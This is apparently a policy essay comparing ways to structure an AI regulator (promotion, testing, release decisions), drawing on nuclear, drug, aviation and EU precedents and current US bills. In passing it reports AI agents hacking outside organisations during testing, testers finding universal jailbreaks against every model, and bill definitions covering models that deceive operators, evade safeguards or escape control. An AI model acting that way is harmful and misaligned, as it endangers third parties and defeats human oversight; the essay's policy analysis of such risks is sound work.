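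In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a precedent. The act opened nuclear technology to private companies under centralised federal oversight, including by the Atomic Energy Commission. They credit this framework with generations of safe American leadership in civil and military nuclear technology. They conclude that a country facing a great-power rival needs a "centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages commercial development.

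This argument supports clear federal rules that serve commercial growth, but several agencies could administer them. The history doesn't settle the matter either, because the AEC both promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power for only about the first two decades of those generations. A separate regulator has done the licensing since 1975, so anything the 1954 framework achieved after that came without the dual mandate.

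Still, of these arguments, only the harm from delay bears directly on whether one body should both promote the industry and decide who gets access. The best answer is that a legislature can require the body deciding access to weigh a model's benefits and the harm of delaying it, without making that body responsible for the industry's success. It would then count the protection a hospital loses while it waits, but would have no reason to consider whether the developer's share of the world market rose.

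### The Food and Drug Administration

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a licensing system for AI models that would resemble the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The FDA is the best-known American example of a body that both judges the evidence on a product and decides whether a company may sell it. According to CSIS, Hassett's idea met resistance from the tech industry and other parts of the White House.

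Companies produce most of that evidence. A drugmaker tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, and submits a plan to the FDA before trying it on people. It then pays for trials, usually in three phases with growing numbers of patients, and sends the results to the agency. The agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists review the data and often redo the analysis. Inspectors may visit the trial sites and the factory. Officials at the same agency then decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. They sometimes ask a committee of outside experts for advice, but they don't have to follow it.

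For Heron, this would mean that the developer ran most of the fifty-network test to an agreed plan and handed over the raw records. Government staff would check them, repeat any parts that looked doubtful and decide on release. The government would need fewer testers than if it ran every test itself, which would partly ease the shortage of experts. But it would have to trust the developer's records more than CAISI did when it tested Fable's safeguards directly.

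The comparison has limits. Drug reviewers can often judge a drug by a plain outcome, such as how many patients were alive after a year, but nobody has an equally settled measure of whether a model is safe to release. A developer may also replace its model within weeks, while an approved drug remains the same molecule. These differences make the FDA's methods hard to copy, but they don't undermine its example of one agency handling both assessment and approval.

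The FDA's example does not support adding promotion, because it suggests that a gatekeeper can take delay seriously without also having to promote its industry. Congress has told the FDA to review research and act on new products promptly. The agency works to review deadlines, which create their own pressures, and it says that helping to speed up medical innovation is part of its mission. But the purpose of all this is public health, and nobody expects the FDA to help American drugmakers outsell foreign ones.

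### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office comes closer to holding all three jobs. The European Commission placed it in the digital policy directorate-general and told it to implement and enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In the same decision, the European Commission (2024) told the Office to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that contributes to competitiveness and growth. The Office therefore has a dual mandate in its founding document, which President Trump's order did not create.

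The European Commission's *European AI Office*, its web page on the subject, lists six units:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

Enforcers and promoters work in different units of the EU's AI Office. The brief of its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, covers innovation and adoption as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also coordinates the development of the EU's AI Factories, a network that gives companies and researchers computing power and support, according to the OECD's policy database.

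Developers do not need the Office's permission to release a general-purpose model in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to act through the Office against developers that break the rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists powers to demand documents, obtain models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A week earlier, legislators had strengthened enforcement and helped innovators in the same law. It widened the Office's supervision of products built on a developer's own models and introduced new regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

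The Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

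In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), describing that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, which the Office had found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies. The Office is not known to have fined a developer or restricted a model.

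It is unclear whether the Office's role in promoting AI has softened its enforcement. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, found the Office "very cooperative" before August, but it had no power then to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its caution since may have more to do with the law. The hacks happened during testing, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found that experts disagree on whether the Office's powers cover a model that is not yet on the market. The Commission maintains that developers' duties last from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the powers are adequate but that the Office lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

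The companies under scrutiny are also American, which makes this a mild test of the dual mandate. Restricting an American model would not directly harm a European developer and might win it customers. But it would hurt European businesses that rely on the model, and the Office has a duty to encourage them to use AI. The European Commission scheduled a European AI Innovation Month to open in Ireland on 14 October, the day Virkkunen spoke about enforcement in Dublin, and to end with a summit on AI adoption that the Office would organise. A serious incident at Mistral, the French developer, would be a harder test, because the Office would then have to consider restricting one of the companies whose competitiveness it is supposed to improve.

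## The case for a licensing body with no duty to promote

A regulator with no responsibility for Mistral's competitiveness could restrict the company's model without failing at part of its own job. Supporters of this kind of licensing body accept that one agency may both test models and decide who may use them. They object only to making that agency promote the industry, and would leave that to a trade ministry or another department.

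In Heron's case, the agency would run the attacks on the fifty networks and then rule on the release. The trade official worried about foreign competitors could still press for a quick decision, but from outside the agency, in a letter or at a hearing, where others could respond.

### Khanna's and Sunstein's proposals

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an independent AI agency modeled on nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors, while promoting nuclear power has been left to others since Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw the review of federal regulations in President Obama's White House, starts from the same precedent in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). His proposal consists of sixteen design notes, which he calls preliminary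 and tentative.

He is firm that the commission should be able to investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, write binding rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. But he writes only that it "might" have the authority to license, and adds, "This is not clear." Without that authority, the commission could stop a model in an emergency, but developers would not need permission for ordinary releases.

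Sunstein is equally unsure whether AI companies should pay for the commission. A levy set by law could raise enough money for the commission to compete with the companies on salaries, which CAISI could not do, and no company could withhold payment in protest. But the commission's income might then rise and fall with the industry's, which would give the commission a slight financial interest in the industry's growth.

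Sunstein prefers five members under a chair to a single head, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. He would also like to shield the members from political pressure, but he thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional power to create an independent commission. Instead, a president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause. Nobody could enforce that promise, but he thinks it could still be important.

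None of the sixteen notes gives the commission a duty to promote AI, and that part of the design doesn't depend on the constitutional question. The AEC had a dual mandate even though it was a five-member commission. The Environmental Protection Agency, which Sunstein sets beside the NRC as another model, has a single head who answers to the president, yet it isn't expected to increase chemical sales. So Congress could keep promotion out of an AI regulator's duties even if the president could dismiss its members at will. But Congress might not be able to protect a regulator who got in the way of a president's plans for American dominance in AI.

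### Why public trust might depend on the split

Sunstein gives two reasons for creating the commission now: present risks and growing public concern. Legislators who share that concern mostly direct it at the companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff draws the same lesson from social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves.

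A government agency that promotes AI is not an AI company, so the objection to the dual mandate needs a further premise, which is that people learn little from an approval unless the body that gave it could comfortably have refused. When a hospital reads that a government laboratory found Heron's safeguards strong, it will want to know whether the laboratory's superiors would have accepted the opposite result. If they were also responsible for increasing exports, the hospital has a reason to discount the report, even if it is accurate. More people would believe the same finding from a regulator with no stake in exports, so on this view the industry itself gains from a regulator with no duty to promote it.

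This matters only to people who follow agencies' mandates closely. Foreign governments and large buyers probably do, but most voters are more likely to judge a regulator by whether something goes wrong. Trust also depends on what the regulator publishes. Sunstein suggests that the commission report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, possibly in a classified and an unclassified version. The hospital would need the unclassified version to learn what the commission had found.

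### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two proposals in early December 2026 gave this position something close to legislative form. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The same week, the Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that both, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

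The MONITOR bill would create a full licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by the government, to do the testing. The bill therefore combines access decisions with oversight of testing more than with testing itself. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

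The SAFE AI Act would link evaluating models and deciding who may use them more closely. Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test each model before anyone used it, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under MONITOR, a developer must wait for approval, whereas under SAFE the Secretary must act to stop a release. An overworked office would therefore delay every model under MONITOR, but might let a dangerous one through under SAFE.

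SAFE also applies before a model is released. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A body with a duty to keep American AI ahead would find that power very hard to use.

The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If the safety standards are among the delayed parts, the Secretary would spend that time with the power to stop a model but few published criteria for using it, much as Howard Lutnick did in June.

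Under SAFE, the president could remove the person making the decision, the Commerce Secretary, who takes office with the Senate's consent but has no protection from dismissal. The testers may be no better protected. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft bill under which the Secretary would appoint the testing centre's director, so a director with findings the Secretary didn't want to hear would owe the job to the Secretary.

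### Does the conflict return through the Commerce Department?

The Commerce Department has a statutory duty to "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the United States. A regulator placed there might have no such duty itself but still work for someone who has one.

The difficulty is legally manageable because the duty is old and general, and courts usually let a later, more specific law prevail. A Secretary who approved a dangerous model could not easily defend the decision by citing the department's general purpose. Congress could remove any doubt by specifying that only the safety standard counts.

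The practical difficulty is greater. The same Secretary runs the programme to export American AI, and under SAFE would personally decide whether to block a model that foreign buyers might be waiting for. MONITOR's regulator would have a little more distance from the Secretary, but the head of a department normally has a large say in its offices' budgets and staff. Members of Congress have not always seen this as a problem. A 2024 bill that would have put an AI safety review office in Commerce called on the government to address extreme risks and to ensure that American industry could "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries".

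The Commerce Department has restricted exports for decades, so it is used to refusing sales. But the June controls applied to a company already out of favour with the administration, so they don't show whether the department would act as readily against one the White House liked, which is what matters for a permanent licensing system.

The simplest remedy would be to put the licensing body under a different department. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That department has no general duty to promote commerce, but its focus on threats might make it too quick to give such orders.

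Congress could also make the regulator independent within a department. When it founded the Energy Department in 1977, it put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission there but freed the commission's members from the Energy Secretary's supervision. A similar clause could let an AI regulator use the Commerce Department's laboratories and staff without taking the Commerce Secretary's instructions on a release. This would require taking the power to block a release away from the Secretary, who has it under the SAFE draft.

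### Testing at the Energy Department

Two other bills would use the Energy Department, which has some of the world's most powerful computers and many people with security clearances. It also eventually inherited the AEC's research, weapons and promotional work.

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered model, even as open source, without complying, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

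Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals" by an energy agency, but the bill doesn't require approval. The agency would test the model and give the developer a formal report on its risks. A developer that cooperated fully could then release the model even if it had done badly in the tests.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledges that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight, but calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because developers must supply information and face a penalty for refusing. This argument has some merit because the bill does not specify when a developer has finished taking part, so an official might delay a release for as long as they kept asking for more material. However, the Energy Secretary could not change which models the bill covers without a joint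 resolution of Congress.

The bill leaves the choice of a permanent regulator for later. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a system of federal oversight to Congress, which could include licensing and a new agency. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a paper by MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, supports this requirement and the inclusion of nationalisation among the options. But the Energy Department would be advising Congress on whether it should keep its own role.

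The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, is narrower. It would have the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, test models for nuclear dangers, including giving out weapons information, evading safeguards and deceiving operators. It would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually, for seven years in all.

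As summarized, the bill would not let the department stop a release. Within the sponsors' camp, Jacobs called its provisions "common-sense guardrails", while an aide to Maloy, the lead sponsor, told Deseret News (2026), "That's not putting guardrails on it." The aide's description fits better, because the bill would produce evidence for later laws.

The Energy Department has its own reasons to want AI to succeed. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) notes that the ATOMIC Act came a week after the White House announced plans to put $5 billion into the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science at several agencies, including the department and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA had already asked AI "innovators" how to use the technology in its critical operations, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National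 Security*. A provision of the U.S. Code, *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, limits the NNSA's spending on AI development to its nuclear security missions. This is at most a partial barrier, because the rest of the department can still run its own national security AI programme.

These interests are milder than a duty to sell. A customer about to install a model has good reason to look for its faults, and probably becomes lenient only after it has bought the model and defended the purchase. The nuclear agency also guards the secrets that a model might reveal, so its duties mostly align when it tests for nuclear risk. That alignment would protect the Hawley-Blumenthal programme less, because the programme would also have to judge threats to labour markets and civil liberties. Neither bill is written to let the department reject a model, so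 any leniency would appear in what it reported.

### Would such a regulator refuse too much?

Removing a regulator's duty to promote may reduce its bias toward approval but make it too cautious, since the public blames regulators for disasters more readily than for delays. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of excessive caution for this reason.

As an invented example, suppose releasing Heron would bring the public $100 million in benefits and carry a 2 percent chance of $2 billion in damage. The expected damage is $40 million, so release is worthwhile. But an official who takes all the blame for harm and gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit would refuse release, because they weigh $10 million in credit against $40 million in blame.

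A duty to promote the industry would change that answer, but it could also let worse models through. If the duty led the official to add $50 million for the developer's export sales, beyond what those sales are worth to the public, the total of $60 million would exceed the expected damage and Heron would go on sale. A model with the same risk but public benefits of only $20 million would also pass, because the official would count $2 million for those benefits plus the same $50 million. An official who counted the public benefits in full would approve Heron and reject the other model. Supporters of a single-purpose licensing body would therefore rather correct its caution directly.

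Sunstein would generally require the commission to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules, through a sentence or two in the statute. To deal with over-refusal, Congress would have to extend that duty to decisions on individual models. SAFE's test, at least as Hashim and colleagues summarise it, is less clear about whether benefits count, since a danger may be "unacceptable" in itself or only in relation to what the model offers. If the commission had to weigh benefits, the laboratory would also have to measure how well Heron helps defenders find holes in their networks. Otherwise, the only figures on benefits would come from the company selling it.

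Deadlines address delay more than refusal. If the developer may go ahead once a deadline passes, the system depends on the agency having enough staff, and a small centre could miss several deadlines if a few companies submitted models in the same month. An official afraid of running out of time might also refuse on the last day to be safe. If the model stays blocked after the deadline, the deadline has little force unless the developer can ask a court to order a decision. A deadline also can't make up for missing science. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluations of severe risks in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist.

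Appeals suit this problem well in one respect, because a developer whose model the agency has refused knows it has lost something and can afford lawyers. The people a bad approval would hurt usually don't know beforehand who they are, so appeals will tend to push a regulator towards approval. Sunstein wants courts to be able to review the commission's rules and fines, and "probably" its emergency orders. SAFE's sponsors promise due process but don't explain in their announcement what an appeal would involve. An ordinary lawsuit could outlast the disputed model's commercial life, so a useful appeal would have to finish in weeks, perhaps before a panel with its own technical staff.

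The standard of proof a regulator must meet matters as much as the speed of appeals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers because it would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. A licensing body that had to meet too high a standard of proof to refuse a licence would approve nearly everything, even if it had no duty to promote the industry.

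## The case for separating the tester from the body that decides access

Even a licensing body with no duty to promote the industry would rule on models by its own test results. Some reformers object to that too, because they think the body that reports what a model can do should not decide who gets it. Under their proposal, a laboratory would report that Heron broke into 31 of 50 networks, and a different body would read the report and rule on the release.

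Supporters of separation worry that an official who both tests a model and decides who may use it could skew the result without falsifying anything. An official inclined to approve Heron might choose easier networks for the test, and one who fears being blamed for approving it might keep testing until something fails. If a separate laboratory had already recorded the result, the official would have to explain any departure from it. Developers may also be more open with a tester that can't stop a sale.

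### Risk assessment and risk management

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, gave this distinction its standard form. The committee studied how federal agencies regulated substances that might cause cancer. Critics accused the agencies of letting the rules they wanted shape their reading of the science, and an industry group proposed having a central panel outside the agencies assess the science instead.

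The committee called the factual part risk assessment. Assessors ask whether a substance causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose and how much of the substance people encounter. They combine the answers into a description of the overall risk, including what they don't know. In risk management, the agency decides what to do about the risk, weighing the assessment against cost, technical feasibility and politics.

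By that standard, Heron's score of 31 out of 50 is only the start of a risk assessment. It shows that the model can do harm, but someone still has to estimate how much more an attacker achieves with Heron than without it, how many attackers would get past the safeguards, and how well defended their targets are. If the laboratory stops at the score, the gatekeeper has to do most of the risk assessment after all.

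The committee advised agencies to keep the two activities distinct in their thinking and on paper, but it opposed putting them in separate organisations, which it warned would cut off conversations that both sides need. Assessors might answer questions that no decision-maker had asked, or give their answers too late. The committee also doubted that an assessment could be purely scientific, because assessors often have to choose an assumption where the evidence runs out, such as how to estimate the risk of low doses in people from the effects of high doses in rats. It recommended that agencies publish a written assessment before deciding, reviewed by outside scientists, that showed which conclusions rested on evidence and which on policy.

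An AI agency could do all of that without splitting in two. It would have to publish Heron's results before ruling on the model, but the American testing centre has stopped releasing its safety reports. European food law assigned assessment and decisions to separate bodies, which the committee had advised against. Since 2002 the European Food Safety Authority has assessed risks in food, and the European Commission and the member states have made the decisions.

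### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. In aviation, those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation.

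The National Transportation Safety Board began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated it from the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The board has to review how other agencies regulate and may reach conclusions critical of them or their officials. Congress found in the act that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the others. An AI tester would face the same difficulty if its own department had cleared a model that later did harm.

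The board still criticises regulators bluntly. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 7613*, an unofficial summary of a bill that responds to the crash, the board found that the FAA had routed helicopters as close as 75 feet vertically to landing jets and had ignored 13 years of monthly close calls. Leaders of two House committees, from both parties, introduced the bill, and 84 members signed on within weeks. An investigator who worked for the Transportation Secretary might have reached the same conclusions, but would have had to publicly criticise another part of the same department.

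The NTSB investigates accidents that have already happened, so nobody can tell it that the harm is hypothetical. A tester of unreleased models lacks that advantage. A laboratory reporting on Heron makes a prediction, and if the gatekeeper rejects that prediction and refuses the release, nobody may ever find out who was right.

### France's experts and its nuclear authority

French nuclear regulation is a closer comparison because the experts gave their opinion before the decision. When EDF, which runs the country's reactors, submitted a safety case, the nuclear safety authority (ASN) could ask a separate public institute (IRSN) for a technical opinion and then decide for itself. ASNR (2026), the annual report of the body that replaced them, dates the institute to 2001 and the authority to 2006. A hearing record from the Assemblée nationale puts the institute's staff at 1,600, about three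 times the authority's 500.

The government proposed merging the two in early 2023. The Assemblée nationale rejected the idea that spring, but parliament gave final approval in April 2024. The merger became law on 21 May, and the new authority (ASNR) began work on 1 January 2025. The law's title presents the reorganisation as a response to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. With new reactors planned and old ones ageing, the government wanted scarce skills in one place and fewer steps between an expert opinion and a ruling. According to the hearing record, the law's fundamental aim is to prevent accidents, more than to merge administrations and budgets.

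Parliament's science office had examined the old system in a July 2023 report, also published by the Assemblée nationale. The office considered fluid relations between the parties indispensable and found the usual description of the system's structure sometimes misleading. The American committee had made a similar argument forty years earlier, that people who assess a risk and people who act on it need to talk to each other.

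The merger's opponents also appealed to that tradition. CGT Équipement's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a trade union paper, lists eight principles for governing nuclear safety. One is that the body making a decision should not control the risk assessment that precedes it. The union describes this principle as internationally recognised for health and environmental risks. Opponents valued the institute's practice of publishing its opinions, because outsiders could see where the authority had departed from them. They also feared that a long reorganisation would distract or drive away the experts France was about to need.

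Parliament made a partial concession by requiring ASNR to distinguish between the people responsible for an expert opinion and those who prepare the decision. The merged authority therefore resembles what the 1983 committee wanted, with two distinct activities in one organisation. Although the law's title refers to the industry's revival, ASNR's job is to oversee civil nuclear activities, and it has no duty to build more reactors.

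The early results mostly concern the reorganisation itself. Support departments merged on the first day and took on a much heavier workload, according to ASNR. The core safety departments spent the first half of 2025 discussing how to reorganise, agreed on principles in June and planned to present a full structure to staff representatives in spring 2026. In March 2026 ASNR nevertheless described itself as fully operational, with its own expertise, and its director general wrote that it had kept up its research, expert and inspection work throughout (ASNR).

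That is the authority's own account of the merger, and it doesn't show whether rulings now come faster or expert opinions have become milder. According to a 2025 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, ASNR also owed parliament's science office two reports by July 2025, one on its resources and one on how the reform had gone. So far, France's experience shows that joining two bodies can occupy their staff for more than a year. Splitting an existing AI agency would probably be just as disruptive, so it would be easier to decide whether to separate the two roles before the agency grows.

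### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no power to block them, which keeps testing separate from decisions about access. However, the institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants British businesses and public services to use much more AI.

The AI Security Institute's mission, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes tests before and after a model's deployment. The institute shares its findings with the developers and works with them to strengthen safeguards.

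The best available measure of how developers used this advice is the time it takes to get past a model's safeguards. The institute's testers look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past every system's safeguards, and protection varied between companies.

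Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the institute, since developers also run their own attacks and hire other testers. The figure also comes from a government press release with a promise to "unlock the full potential of AI", as one would expect from a department with a promotional role. But according to the same release, every system remained vulnerable. The release also states that the report is not meant to make policy recommendations, so in public the institute limits itself to assessment.

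The AI Security Institute has also kept publishing. In May and June 2026 it released work on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, a benchmark of whether they admit to being AI when users ask, and parts of its evaluation software. It also announced cooperation with Australia and Germany. In July it ran the cyber evaluations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both the institute and the American centre sit in departments that promote AI, so that alone can't explain the centre's silence.

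Britain is a fairly weak test of whether such a department pressures its testers. Most of the models come from American companies, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to one. The institute also has no legal right to see a model. It depends on the developers' goodwill, and perhaps on the US government's, if unconfirmed reports are right that US officials asked developers to let American agencies test first.

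### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

A tester doesn't have to be a public body. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" of policymakers, companies and advocates who want independent assessments. The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party.

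A month earlier, a discussion draft from the same two offices would have had CAISI both evaluate AI systems and license the independent verification organisations (IVOs). The draft, outlined in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, gave CAISI a budget of $100 million a year. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), instead gives the licensing to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.

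Only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need an IVO. The IVO would assess the company's written framework for managing catastrophic risk, as well as its governance, monitoring and repairs. The assessment would cover models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

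Under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private assessor would therefore have to judge whether Heron's benefits to hospitals are worth the chance of a disaster. In the 1983 committee's terms, that is risk management, and skill at attacking computer networks doesn't qualify anyone to do it. So the bill takes the legal power to stop a model away from the tester but leaves the tester much of the judgement. Congress could fix this by asking IVOs to estimate risks and test safeguards, and leaving an accountable official to weigh the risks against the benefits.

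An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

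This separates the people who detect a danger from the person who acts on it. But the Secretary, who acts on the danger and appoints the official who licenses the IVOs, also promotes AI exports. The sponsors also see the bill as serving both safety and AI promotion. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes him as saying that the bill will protect Americans and keep the country "the global leader in AI".

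Trahan has since revised the bill, most clearly in how it treats the states. The July version would have barred states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers where catastrophic risk was concerned. Its sponsors had laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in mind. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. A state that thought the federal verifiers too lenient could therefore demand more. The new text still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on, although Trahan says they are still talking.

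### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under the July bill, a developer has to "retain" an IVO, so the company would pick its own assessor and presumably pay it. An IVO that wants to keep a client worth millions of dollars a year has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies were in this position before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

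The bill's supporters rely on the threat that a verifier could lose its licence. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, favours competing organisations that can improve their methods and a government that can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that licensing assessors is more flexible than writing detailed technical standards into law. Both points are fair, but they concern the quality of methods more than the temptation to please a client. Competition might make that temptation worse, because a developer who dislikes a strict verifier can hire another.

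The threat of losing its licence would also be nearly the only pressure on an IVO to assess models properly, since the bill protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The IVO would keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make, which gives it a reason to put problems in writing.

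Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. ARI gives a similarly mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). OpenAI, one of the companies that would need an IVO, supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). This may mean that the assessments are workable, or that OpenAI doesn't expect them to hurt it much.

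The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to separate AI companies from their assessors through a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise. They would therefore have private auditors do the technical work under government oversight.

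There is good evidence that this kind of arrangement can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the assignment alone may not explain the result. A measurement of chimney smoke is also far easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a company manages catastrophic risk well.

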